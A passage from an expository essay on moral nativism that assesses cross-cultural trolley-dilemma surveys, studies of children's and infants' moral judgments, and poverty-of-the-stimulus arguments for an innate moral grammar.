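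The views do conflict as psychology, though. A brain is finite, so there must be some finite description of how it judges new cases. But that description might list billions of connections between nerve cells and contain nothing that resembles the prohibition of battery. Mikhail needs a much shorter description in terms of causes, ends, means and wrongs. Finite memory doesn't guarantee that one exists, so he has to show that it does by writing down the rules and testing them.

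John Mikhail has partly worked out the rules he thinks people follow in judging battery and homicide. If everyone turned out to have an unconscious rule against battery, people would at least sometimes judge by principles. A particularist could still argue that applying the rule takes plenty of judgment, for instance in deciding whether an act's good effects outweigh its bad ones.

Even if a grammar explained judgments about battery, that would be weak evidence that one explains judgments about loyalty, gratitude or fairness. Courts have spent centuries defining battery because they have to decide who is liable for it, but nobody has needed a comparable definition of ingratitude. If a friend who once lent you money for rent asks you for a job reference they don't deserve, how much you owe them may depend on how hard it was for them to lend the money, whether they have kept mentioning it,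 and who else wants the job. There might be rules for all this, but finding a rule about harmful contact would hardly make that more likely. Hauser and colleagues say that most of their examples concern harm and that it is too early to tell whether the theory can also explain judgments about rescue, sharing and acts that people condemn as disgusting, though they have a hunch that it can.

Mahlmann is more confident, and proposes that principles of equality, altruism and respect for others guide moral judgment across a wide range of cases. For example, he thinks it uncontroversial that children at a birthday party should get equal party favors. His principle of just distribution requires people to receive amounts in proportion to how they score on a criterion that suits what is being distributed. The criterion might be hours worked for wages, and medical need for hospital beds.

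The principle that equals should be treated equally is real and applies to new cases, but someone has to supply the criterion for what counts as equal. Mahlmann himself observes that political struggles over equality have mostly been about this criterion. People accepted the principle but fought over whether rights belong to everyone or only to those of noble birth, and over whether women count as fully human. A particularist would expect people to agree on the principle and still need judgment to choose the criterion. To show that this judgment is unnecessary, Mahlmann would need rules that pick the criterion for a new kind of good before anyone has asked people what they think is fair.

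## Do people in different cultures judge by the same principles?

Most respondents to Hauser's first web survey were Americans, so a rule that fits their verdicts could be specific to their culture. If everyone is born with a universal moral grammar, its effects should also appear among people who grew up with different laws, religions and ways of making a living.

### What would have to be the same?

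People around the world don't all give the same verdicts. In Hauser's survey, 11% approved of shoving a man off a footbridge to save five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), a later web survey, reported an average of 51% across countries. Awad and colleagues note that approval of such sacrifices has been rising for decades, and that about a third of their participants were young, college-educated men. They also asked what the man on the bridge should do, whereas Hauser had asked what was permissible.

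A factor could move people's judgments in the same direction in every society, even if overall approval rates differ. For example, if using someone as a means makes an act worse, people in every society should approve of it less than of a similar act that harms someone as a side effect. In one society, 90% might approve of the act with the side effect and 80% of the act that uses someone as a means, while in another the rates might be 40% and 30%.

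Judgments can vary in the same direction across cultures without a moral grammar being the cause. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports substantial evidence that adults condemn a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accept it. Five of the seven societies were small-scale. The pattern may well be universal, but Mikhail's deontic rules contain nothing about distance or authority.

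### Principles with switches

Hauser explains the differences between cultures with parameters. In his lectures, he says that biology presents options and each culture selects from them, which determines whether people speak Korean or French and which killings they consider permissible. Dwyer's constraints leave similar room for upbringing. On this view, children everywhere already expect that killing needs a justification, and they learn which justifications count from what adults say.

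Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, objected that nobody had specified the parameters. Linguists can name some of theirs, and a good one explains several facts at once. English puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns, while Japanese reverses both orders. Attributing both facts to one parameter is a testable claim, because languages that mix the two orders count against it. Moral nativists haven't made a comparably testable claim. They would also need parameters for what counts as a moral matter. Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021), in *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, describe research in which people in India and Brazil treated as moral matters actions that Westerners tend to see as convention or personal choice.

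Rex and Abrantes (2016), in *Moral Nativism*, likewise found little evidence for principles and parameters in moral judgment, although they think people learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for it somehow. The philosopher Michael Dale defends a looser kind of nativism called the Innate Biases Model, in which evolution gave people a capacity for acquiring norms, along with biases that make some moral beliefs more likely to catch on than others. A society with a very strange rule would refute a principles-and-parameters theory whose parameters don't allow that rule, but under a theory of biases it would only be unexpected.

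### The same order in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues collected their data on Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study dilemmas about self-driving cars. Visitors could also choose a "Classic" mode, which presented three trolley cases in random order: Switch (also called Bystander), Loop and Footbridge. The analysis covers 70,000 participants in ten languages, with at least 200 from each country included.

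In all 42 countries, people chose to sacrifice the one person most often in Switch (81% on average), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%). An earlier project found more support for Switch than for Loop in 17 of 19 countries, but many of its samples were too small to confirm such a modest difference.

The gap between Switch and Loop matters most for double effect, since nobody pushes anyone in either case. This gap was about the same size in every country with a large sample. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied even among those countries, so culture seems to strongly influence how people judge pushing. This pattern is strong evidence for nativism, because the subtle distinction, which few people can explain, was more uniform than the obvious one.

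But Loop differs from Switch in more than the role of the victim. The side track leads back to the five, so anyone who doubts that a body can stop a trolley has a reason not to pull the lever. Mikhail's Man-in-Front, which keeps the loop but has a heavy object on it to slow the trolley, would have been a better comparison.

The overall level of approval varied much more. In the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, which is how easily people can form new relationships, Awad and colleagues found that higher mobility went with more willingness to sacrifice one person. The correlations were 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Other research has found that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices. Losing someone's trust is more serious where it is hard to find new friends, so people there may keep such opinions to themselves. Some of the variation between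 countries could then reflect moral performance rather than competence, though Awad and colleagues also think that social pressure might make certain ideas unthinkable.

### Does pushing matter everywhere?

Greene and colleagues found that Americans object most to a harm when it is a means and the agent also uses personal force, meaning their own muscles. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated those experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. Participants rated acts from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The table shows the results for the trolley stories.

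| | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points an act loses if it takes personal force | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Extra points that personal force costs if the harm is a means | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| The same, including people who already knew such dilemmas | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.17 |

Personal force made an act less acceptable in all three clusters, in both the trolley and speedboat dilemmas. The combined effect of force and means was clear only in the West. Bago and colleagues required the data to be at least ten times as likely with the effect as without it. The Southern result just missed that standard, and the Eastern result fell far short. However, they had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this analysis and ended up with 323 in the East and 690 in the South, because their strict criteria excluded 81% of all participants, often for having met moral dilemmas before. When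 they excluded nobody, the effect was also clear in the East, though only in the trolley dilemmas. The study therefore doesn't show that Eastern participants lack the combined effect.

A simpler comparison in the same study is more relevant to Mikhail. In one story a switch diverts the trolley, and in the other a switch drops a man in front of it. Neither requires pushing anyone, yet people in all three clusters judged dropping the man worse. Double effect predicts this, but so does Waldmann and Dieterich's proposal that people focus on whatever the agent moves, since only the second switch moves the victim. The Loop case doesn't have that problem. Together, the two surveys make it fairly likely that using someone as a means counts against an act in many countries, at least among people with internet access.

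Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, tested more principles in fewer places. They gave 327 Russians the 32 scenarios that Cushman and colleagues had used, and compared their answers with those of 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. People in both samples judged harm caused by action worse than harm caused by omission, harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm involving physical contact worse than harm without it. The 18 pairs of scenarios, analyzed separately for men and women in each sample, gave 72 comparisons. All 72 went in the expected direction, and 58 were statistically significant.

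The levels differed again, and strictness varied with gender as well as nationality. On the scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), Western men averaged 4.44, Russian men 3.98, Western women 3.89 and Russian women 3.72. The difference between the Russian and Western women was not significant.

### Killing and letting die in two villages

Small-scale societies are a harder test of whether different cultures share moral principles than Russia and the United States are. Those two countries both have cities, universities and criminal codes, and their philosophers have read many of the same books.

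Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan morality*, translated moral dilemmas into Tseltal for a rural Maya community in Mexico. Participants there judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, as Western participants do, but judged harmful actions no worse than harmful omissions. For example, they judged letting a man walk in front of a truck that would otherwise hit five people about as bad as calling him into its path. A more educated, urban group of Maya did distinguish between actions and omissions. According to a summary in The Psychologist, Abarbanell and Hauser suspect that the rural result has to do with "highly intertwined social relations and their associated obligations." Such obligations could make failing to warn someone a serious wrong.

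The missing distinction, the action principle, is the one that Cushman and colleagues' participants could explain best. Perhaps people can state it because their culture teaches it, while the principle about means, which most participants couldn't state, is closer to innate. This is little more than a guess, since there are only three principles to compare.

Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, tested similar cases in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. Because trolleys are rare there, they added stories about stampeding cattle. A man can close a gate to turn the herd toward one person instead of five, or push someone off a fence into the gap to stop the herd.

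They first asked 95 adults what they would do. In the cattle stories, 93.9% would close the gate and 62.1% would push the man off the fence. In the trolley stories, 93.5% would pull the lever and 78.1% would push the man, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second study, 120 adults rated such acts from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Pulling the lever averaged 3.70 and pushing the man 3.64, while closing the gate averaged 3.68 and pushing the man off the fence 3.44. Neither difference was significant, and their sizes, 0.06 and 0.24 standard deviations, were far below the 0.99 that Feltz and May found for comparable studies. Like the rural Maya, the villagers did not judge actions worse than omissions, and if anything they slightly preferred the actions.

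So the results from this village only weakly support a universal principle about means. The villagers may have the principle but let the number of deaths outweigh it. Nearly three quarters of their unprompted comments included utilitarian reasoning, for instance that one death is better than five. Some of this reasoning was practical, such as one person's remark that burying five people is a lot of work.

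A person can refuse to kill without following a rule against killing. Winking and Koster describe a study of the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who rarely chose to sacrifice one man for five. The study's researchers attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. Someone who refuses for that reason is weighing consequences, including some the story doesn't mention.

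### Ten societies and a poisoned well

Double effect only makes sense if people care about what an agent intends. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues examined that assumption with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including hunter-gatherers, herders and farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

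Each participant heard four stories, in which a character hits someone, poisons a well, takes someone's bag or eats forbidden food. In some versions the character acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the character had a reason not to do it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

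Overall, intention made the odds of a judgment one point more severe about five times as high. It mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no significant overall effect among Himba herders in Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. On Yasawa it made no clear difference in any of the four stories. Its effect also varied with the kind of wrong, multiplying the odds by 20 for theft, by 7 for poisoning and by only 1.5 for the food taboo.

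Barrett and colleagues also asked about possible excuses for hitting someone. Nearly everywhere, people largely excused a man who hit an attacker, or who hit someone blocking the way to a bucket he needed to put out a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes were good excuses in Los Angeles but not in Yasawa. No society accepted the excuse that the man believed hitting weak people toughens them up.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society consider an agent's reasons in some way, but they reject the strong hypothesis that intentions play much the same part in most moral judgments everywhere.

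### A different setting or a different grammar?

Arutyunova and colleagues, including Hauser, object that Barrett and colleagues treat any exception as refuting universality, when some variation is to be expected. All languages have hierarchical structure, for example, but they arrange their parts differently. Arutyunova and colleagues write that the variation in morality "should be constrained and predictable, once the system is well-understood." That is a reasonable goal, but nobody had predicted the results from Yasawa.

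It would also be odd to treat the role of intention as merely a setting that can vary between cultures. Mikhail's fuller definition of battery includes intent, and his distinction between means and side effects depends on what the agent is trying to do. A society that never considered intention would need a different prohibition and a different main exception, which would make it a counterexample to his grammar.

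Yasawa probably isn't such a society. People there accepted self-defense and the fire as excuses, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because an onlooker can see an attack or a fire without thinking about anyone's intentions. The excuses fit Mikhail's idea of battery as a wrong that certain circumstances can justify, but they don't show that intention is part of it. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes better evidence, an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. But when the researchers directed people's attention to thoughts, the Yasawans' judgments changed more than those of the other groups. They can evidently use intentions, even if they don't usually do so in these stories. A defender of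 moral grammar may fairly call this a difference in performance, since the verdicts changed when the experimenters changed the suspected cause, how much people attend to thoughts.

Barrett and Saxe reject the idea that cultures differ in how much weight they give intention overall. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related, but the same people distinguish carefully between breaking a neighbor's bucket by accident and on purpose. Americans ignore intentions when judging speeding but care about them when judging reckless driving. In the data from the ten societies, the weight people gave intention varied about as much from story to story as from society to society. Even the harsh verdicts on accidental poisoning may come from a different view of the facts. Where water is scarce, people may think that nobody should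 put anything in a well without being sure what it is.

This supports the idea of a shared moral psychology but counts against the parameter version. A parameter for intention should have much the same effect wherever intention is relevant. Hauser could instead propose separate parameters for theft, incest and wells, but he would soon need as many parameters as there are customs.

The difference between actions and omissions looks like a better candidate. Suppose children learn from the adults around them whether omissions count as much as actions or less, and that these are the only two settings. This leads to three predictions, any of which could fail. Societies should fall into two groups, with few in between. People who judge silence in the truck story to be as bad as killing should also judge letting a neighbor's money blow away to be as bad as stealing it. And there should be no society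 where people consistently judge omissions worse than actions.

Existing results don't offer much support for the idea that a moral principle is either on or off in a person. Among Cushman and colleagues' participants, the difference between judgments of actions and omissions was over six times as large in one story as in another, which seems more like a matter of degree. A defender could say that the principle is on in all these people and that details of the stories affect how strongly it shows. But someone would then have to specify those details before collecting the answers.

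### From universal to innate

Even a universal principle might not be innate. Cooking pots have their opening at the top everywhere, for example, but that design isn't innate. Awad and colleagues think it appropriate to attribute the shared order of the trolley cases to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. A later study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, points out that they offer no evidence for this explanation. Even if it is correct, a basic cognitive process may be neither innate nor specific to morality.

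Societies may share a principle because they face the same problem. Any group has to stop its members from attacking each other, and few people would want to live in one that didn't let them fight back against an attacker with a knife. Different groups could have independently made an exception for self-defense many times.

People may also learn the same thing independently. Children everywhere get knocked over, sometimes by accident and sometimes on purpose, and can discover that the child who did it on purpose is likely to do it again.

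Or the principle may have spread between cultures. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that moral psychologists usually consider only nature and nurture, and overlook culture as a third source of information. Most of the countries in the big surveys have laws, schools and religions that descend from a few common sources. Barrett and colleagues studied small-scale societies partly for this reason, but even those are rarely isolated. The Nicaraguan village has a long history of contact with the British, and nearly everyone in it is Catholic. The villagers' ratings showed little sign of double effect, even though the principle comes from Catholic moral theology.

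The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as apparently universal, but their content as variable. People might be born with an ability to learn whatever norms they find around them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers discusses learning biases and emotional learning mechanisms of this sort in *Innateness in Mind*. Such an ability would give Mikhail's hypothesis little support, because it could be innate even if no principle about battery is.

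These explanations make different predictions. If a principle spread from a common source, societies with closely related religions and legal traditions should judge more alike than societies without such ties, even if they are far apart. If it solves a shared problem, it should be weaker where the problem is less serious. The best evidence for a moral grammar would therefore be a universal principle that, like the rule for where English speakers can contract "is," has no obvious use. The small difference in how people judge Switch and Loop is perhaps the best candidate, since it's hard to see what a group gains from it. It could still be a by-product of something useful, such as wariness of people who use others.

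To rule out shared learning, researchers would have to know what children experience and show that this experience isn't enough to teach them the principle. They could also look for children who draw a distinction that the adults around them don't. Young babies in Japan can hear the difference between "r" and "l," which Japanese adults struggle to hear, so the babies can't have learned it from their parents' speech. If small children in the Nicaraguan village distinguished means from side effects more sharply than their parents do, it would be hard to argue that their parents had taught them the distinction.

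## Do children know more about right and wrong than they have been taught?

To argue from the poverty of the moral stimulus, nativists have to compare what children know about morality with what they have had the chance to learn. The argument has four premises:

1. Children judge acts by a certain principle, such as the principle of double effect.
2. They already do so by a certain age.
3. The evidence they have received by that age fits the principle, but it fits other principles equally well.
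4. A general learner, with good powers of memory and inference but no specifically moral knowledge, could not reliably pick out the right principle from that evidence.

If all four are true, something specifically moral in the child must have favored the right principle from the start.

The third premise is an empirical claim about what parents, playmates and picture books supply, and researchers could check it by recording what children see and hear. Nativists nevertheless asserted it for a long time without measuring any of this. The premise is easier to defend for principles that appear earlier, because younger children have seen less wrongdoing.

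Nativists also need to argue for each principle separately, because a child might learn that hitting is wrong without innate help but need a lot of it to learn when a harm counts as a side effect.

### Intentions, accidents and snack-time rules

Double effect is about what agents intend, so a child who ignores intentions can't be using it. Piaget thought that children judge mainly by outcomes until they are about eight. *Development of understanding of intentionality and moral judgments in preschoolers*, a study of 344 children between three and six, puts the change earlier. The three- to five-year-olds generally judged by outcomes, while the six-year-olds had begun to consider intentions as well.

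Children show that they can judge others by their intentions at a younger age when the task is simpler. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin (2018) used a live puppet show, originally made for infants, in which characters try to help or hinder someone and either succeed or fail. Even the younger preschoolers could give intention priority over outcome when they evaluated the puppets.

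Children have more trouble judging someone who acts on a false belief, such as a person who hands a friend a glass of milk without knowing it has gone sour. In *False Belief Understanding and Moral Judgment in Young Children*, Ochoa, Rodini and Moses (2022) simplified their task for a second study with 109 children and 42 adults. Four-year-olds who were good at understanding false beliefs then judged intentions appropriately, though all the children still struggled to base rewards and punishments on those intentions. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) also found that children can in principle take false beliefs into account, and they attribute the usual failures to performance.

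The better results on easier tasks support that explanation. But in the study by Ochoa and colleagues, the four-year-olds who judged intentions well were the ones who understood other minds well. An empiricist would expect this, because knowing that people can be mistaken is as useful in hide-and-seek as it is in moral judgment.

Young children also distinguish moral rules from conventions. Researchers in the tradition of the psychologist Elliot Turiel ask them whether an act would be all right if the teacher had no rule against it. Children between three and five tend to say that hitting would still be wrong, but that sitting in the wrong place at snack time would not. Proft and Rakoczy found that a person's state of mind mattered more for moral offenses than for breaches of convention at every age they tested.

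Children distinguish moral from conventional offenses early, but this is weak evidence of innate moral knowledge. Dwyer found the distinction hard to explain by instruction, because parents say "stop that" about both kinds of offense. A general learner could instead use other children's reactions, since a child who gets hit cries, while children rarely cry when someone takes the wrong seat at snack time.

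### Trolleys for preschoolers

Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian (2010), in *The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children*, tested 207 preschoolers and 28 adults in three experiments. The large majority of three- to five-year-olds favored hurting one person to save five, but not hurting five to save one. However, most of them accepted hurting the one person only if the agent did not have to touch the victim. Bucciarelli (2015), in *Moral dilemmas in females*, reports that in the study's versions of the two standard cases, 88% of the children said it was right to pull a cord (Bystander) and 25% said it was right to push a person (Footbridge). Pellizzoni and colleagues considered the children's answers remarkably similar to those of adults.

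The gap is very large, but the children may have been repeating a rule they had been taught. The experimenters asked whether the right thing to do was to "push the person or not push him." Bucciarelli points out that a child could ignore the whole story and answer that pushing people is bad. "Don't push" must be among the first rules that most children hear. The same objection applies to an unpublished study that Mikhail describes, in which 30 children between eight and twelve each judged one story, with 15 children per story. When battery was a side effect, 14 of the 15 children (93%) accepted the act, compared with six of 15 (40%) when it was the means.

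Mikhail's theory requires that children distinguish means from side effects, not just pushing from pulling. Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie reported in 2022 that preschoolers use the means-ends structure of intention to make moral judgments. This is the kind of evidence the first two premises require, and it is harder to dismiss as a reaction to the word "push."

The evidence on physical contact is much less clear. In *Should more be saved?*, Michelin, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010) asked children to choose between saving five people through contact and saving three without it, when either choice would harm one person. Children who spoke only Italian did not prefer saving five until they were six. Children from a Slovenian-Italian background already preferred it at four and five, and Slovenian-Italian adults were also more willing to use contact than adults who spoke only Italian. The children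 therefore differed in the same direction as the adults of their communities, as one would expect if they were learning from those adults.

### Counting the people saved

If an innate principle of double effect guided children's judgments, children should at least share adults' reluctance to kill one person as a means of saving five. Bucciarelli tested this in Turin with 42 children aged nine or ten, 42 adolescents aged 13 or 14, and 42 university students. Each of six stories had two versions. In the harsher version, the participant would personally push someone to his death as a means of saving five strangers. In the milder version, someone else would act without touching the victim, the death would be a side effect, and the participant would be one of the five saved.

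| Age group | Said the act was right, harsher version | Said the act was right, milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Children, 9–10 | 75% | 80% |
| Adolescents, 13–14 | 36% | 66% |
| Adults | 19% | 49% |

The versions differed in nearly everything that affects adults' judgments of trolley cases, but the children's judgments hardly changed. The children approved of the harsher acts in three quarters of their answers, so they weren't simply reacting to the word "push". When they gave reasons, they mostly mentioned the number of people saved.

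All but one of the adults were women, so Bucciarelli limits the conclusion to females. Among them the difference is just as large, with 75% approval of the harsher acts from girls and 17% from women. After a second experiment, which included stories where acting would kill five people to save one, Bucciarelli rejected the idea that children simply prefer acting to doing nothing. On Bucciarelli's account, children think about one possibility at a time. They consider what happens if you act because the story describes it, see that five people are saved, and approve.

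This is a problem for Mikhail, who holds that the distinction between means and side effects doesn't change between the ages of eight and 65. His own small study found that children of about the same age made the distinction. The children in Turin judged 12 of these stories, so some of them may have settled on saving the most people and repeated that answer. But the adults also judged 12 and still answered the two versions differently.

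Children's moral judgments also differ from their grammar. Young children reportedly never misplace a contraction, but nine-year-olds who approve of pushing a man under a train are making many judgments that a proponent of moral grammar should count as errors.

A nativist can answer that some innate traits, such as beards, develop late. That would save the claim that the principle of double effect is innate, but not the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, because someone who first applies the principle at 14 has had 14 years to learn it.

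### Babies, helpers and hinderers

Babies would make the third premise much easier to defend, since nobody has explained right and wrong to a six-month-old. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a character that was trying to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up, and a hinderer pushed it down. Most infants then chose the helper when they could pick one of the two. They also picked the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the ability to evaluate individuals by their social interactions is innate, as Scarf and colleagues (2012) report in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*

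Scarf and colleagues suspected that infants just like whichever character they associate with bouncing, since the climber bounced when it reached the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effects of bouncing and social cues and argued that infants' preference depends on whether the climber gazes toward its goal. Without the gaze, an infant might not realize that the climber wants to go up.

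Other researchers then had trouble reproducing the preference. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues repeated the hill experiment with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories for *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Infants chose the helper about half the time, as they would if they had no preference. According to the project's description, the researchers had picked the 2007 study partly because it was the most widely cited demonstration of social evaluation in infants.

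Supporters of the original finding now rely more on other scenarios. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used video calls to show infants at home videos of a bear that keeps dropping its ball. One rabbit always returns the ball, and another always runs off with it. Afterward, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit, for an average of 10.1 seconds compared with 6.6 seconds for the other rabbit.

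But the preference was less clear when one of the rabbits behaved inconsistently. In a second experiment, one rabbit acted out of character after four consistent acts. Only 27 of 48 infants then looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, and statistical tests gave conflicting results about whether there was any preference. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and the infants showed no sign of a preference. Woo and colleagues still think that infants prefer helpers overall, citing meta-analyses that include failed replications. They may be right, but the people a baby meets are rarely as consistent as the rabbits in the first experiment.

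Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, a doctoral thesis that argues for general learning, says that moral psychologists mainly treat infant studies as evidence for an innate moral capacity. The hill experiment was therefore important to the wider case for an innate moral sense, but it mattered much less to Mikhail's hypothesis, which Dwyer, Hauser and Mikhail had all developed before 2007 on other grounds. Choosing a puppet isn't the same as judging an act forbidden, and even a solid preference for helpers wouldn't show that infants grasp battery or double effect. The main effect of the failed replication is that nativists, without clear moral judgments from babies, have to rely on evidence from preschoolers.

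### Do children answer like their mothers?

If children learn moral judgment from their parents, they should agree more with their own parents than with other children's parents. *Young Children Respond to Moral Dilemmas Like Their Mothers* (Dworazik, Kärtner and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 56 German children aged three to six and their mothers. Its dilemmas used a ball rolling downhill instead of a train, and an injury instead of a death. Besides Bystander, Footbridge and Drop Man, they included Implied Consent, where you can push a child out of the ball's way but will slightly injure that child, and Expensive Equipment, where you can save a pile of toys by letting the ball hit a child.

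Children gave the same answer as their own mothers 71.1% of the time, or on about 3.6 of the five stories. When the researchers paired children with random mothers from the sample, they agreed 57.5% of the time, or on about 2.9 stories.

In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 75 pairs at a children's hospital in Mexico City. Agreement was 56%, compared with 48% for random pairs, and was not significant for any single story. The table shows how many people in each group said that the character should act.

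| Case | German mothers | German children | Mexican mothers | Mexican children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | 79% | 77% | 83% | 65% |
| Drop Man | 36% | 57% | 60% | 55% |
| Footbridge | 18% | 55% | 23% | 45% |
| Implied Consent | 82% | 75% | 37% | 55% |
| Expensive Equipment | 9% | 37% | 5% | 39% |

These German figures come from Jean-Tron and colleagues. Dworazik and colleagues themselves mention only two German mothers who would save the toys, which would be about 4%.

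Both groups of mothers judged Bystander differently from Drop Man, and Drop Man differently from Footbridge. The German children distinguished only Bystander from Drop Man, which Dworazik and colleagues interpret as applying the principle of double effect without the contact principle. But the trapdoor in Drop Man also moves the victim and makes them fall, so a child might just dislike dropping people through trapdoors. A version of Collapse Bridge, where the victim falls as a side effect, would have been a better comparison.

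The Mexican children's answers followed the same order as the adults', but the differences were too small to be significant. Jean-Tron and colleagues conclude that preschoolers have not yet internalized either principle. But the children also gave no clear answer in a control story where redirecting the ball would hurt five children to spare one, so some of them probably didn't follow the stories. This weakens the evidence for that conclusion. The Mexican children were also younger on average than the German children (4.4 years against 5.0), and most had a chronic illness.

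Agreement within families shows that mothers pass something on to their children, but not what it is. An innate principle that everyone shares can't explain why families differ. But nativists never denied that upbringing has some influence, and mothers also pass on genes. If lessons at home caused the agreement, one might expect it to grow as children get older, but in the German sample it didn't. Older children were more willing than younger ones to act in Footbridge and Drop Man, which took them further from their mothers' answers.

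The responses to Implied Consent are the best hint of learning in the table. German mothers favored pushing the child to safety far more often than Mexican mothers did, and German and Mexican children differed in the same direction by about half as much. There is no such hint in the responses to Drop Man, where the two groups of mothers differed by 24 points but the children's answers were nearly identical.

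### Fifty reprimands a day

Agreement with a mother is an indirect measure of what a child has been exposed to. *Gramática Moral Universal* (Rex, 2016), a critique of the linguistic analogy, cites a more direct one. Drawing on several empirical studies, the psychologist Martin Hoffman estimated that children between two and ten receive about 50 reprimands a day from their parents. That is more than 15,000 a year, so a child would have heard over 45,000 by the age of five.

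The philosophers Shaun Nichols, Jesse Prinz and Kim Sterelny use this kind of evidence against the third premise. Children break things, hit each other and grab what they want every day, and adults respond. Children also see forbidden acts all the time, and someone usually says that they are forbidden. Language learners get much less correction. People don't usually say ungrammatical sentences just to label them as bad, and in a 1970 study by Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, parents often approved of their children's ungrammatical sentences.

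Adults also explain their moral judgments to children. According to Hoffman, parents often point out how much the other child is suffering and make clear who caused it. A parent who says "look, she's crying because you took her bear" tells the child what the act was, whom it hurt and that it was wrong. An angry face is also evidence that an act was wrong. On Prinz's emotional theory, a child who comes to share the anger has learned a large part of morality.

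Sterelny adds that children also learn from stories and play. Songs, myths and picture books often show virtue rewarded and vice punished, and children argue about who gets what until someone proposes that one of them cut the cake and the other choose. In Sterelny's view, adults arrange this environment so that children can learn from it by trial and error. We then don't need innate principles to explain why nearly every child develops morality, because nearly every child grows up in surroundings that other people have prepared.

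This list makes it hard to call the moral stimulus poor in any ordinary sense. But Rex, who finds the nativist argument unconvincing, concedes that the amount of input doesn't settle the matter. Children also hear an enormous amount of language. Hearing "don't hit" 10,000 times provides little more information than hearing it ten times, so the question is whether the input contains enough information to account for what the child ends up knowing.

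### What the scolding leaves out

Dwyer, Huebner and Hauser accept that children get reprimanded, but argue that the instructions are much cruder than the knowledge children end up with. A child who hears "always keep your promises" somehow works out when it is all right to break one. Mikhail's principles make the gap look even wider, since parents don't talk about means and side effects, and most wouldn't be able to.

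Rex answers that real instruction is less crude than that because it comes with reasons. If you tell a child to keep a promise because a friend is counting on it, the child has a clue about what to do when the friend no longer cares. This answer works well for promises but less well for double effect, because the reason "you hurt him" is equally true whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

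Sceptics can also question how much there is to learn. Linguists with far more data than any child, and decades to study it, still can't fully state the rules that a five-year-old has mastered. Sripada sees no such difficulty in morality, where children learn fairly concrete norms such as sharing toys and not hitting. The principle of double effect is more abstract, but theologians wrote it down centuries ago. It is less clear whether people follow it, as the disputes over contact and personal force show. A nativist could reasonably say that psychologists are still looking for the moral equivalent of the contraction rule.

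Parents can reveal a distinction through their behavior without mentioning it. Suppose one child pushes a boy off a tricycle to get it, and another races for a free tricycle knowing that this will knock over the boy's tower. If adults judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, they should tend to be angrier with the first child, and children are good at noticing who is in trouble. This is a problem for the nativist, because either adults' everyday reactions reflect the principle, in which case children have evidence for it, or they don't, in which case it isn't obvious that adults use the principle outside of experiments.

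A nativist can reply that the evidence exists but is too weak to learn from, since the distinction affects adults only modestly when contact doesn't differ. In the tricycle example, the first child also used physical force, took something from someone and hurt a person instead of damaging a tower, and any of these could explain the extra anger. A child would need many well-matched episodes to isolate the difference that matters, and few families can provide them.

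Hoffman's estimate doesn't show how many such episodes there are, because it counts reprimands without sorting them by what the child was trying to do. Researchers could record families for several weeks, pick out every harm that a child caused on purpose or could have foreseen, and compare how adults reacted to harms caused as a means and similarly serious harms caused as a side effect. They could then test whether children who had seen more of these contrasts drew the distinction earlier. Even a complete record would address only the third premise. The fourth depends on how much a general learner can extract from a few noisy examples, which researchers can now calculate using statistical models of learning.

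## Could ordinary learning find the rules from a few examples?

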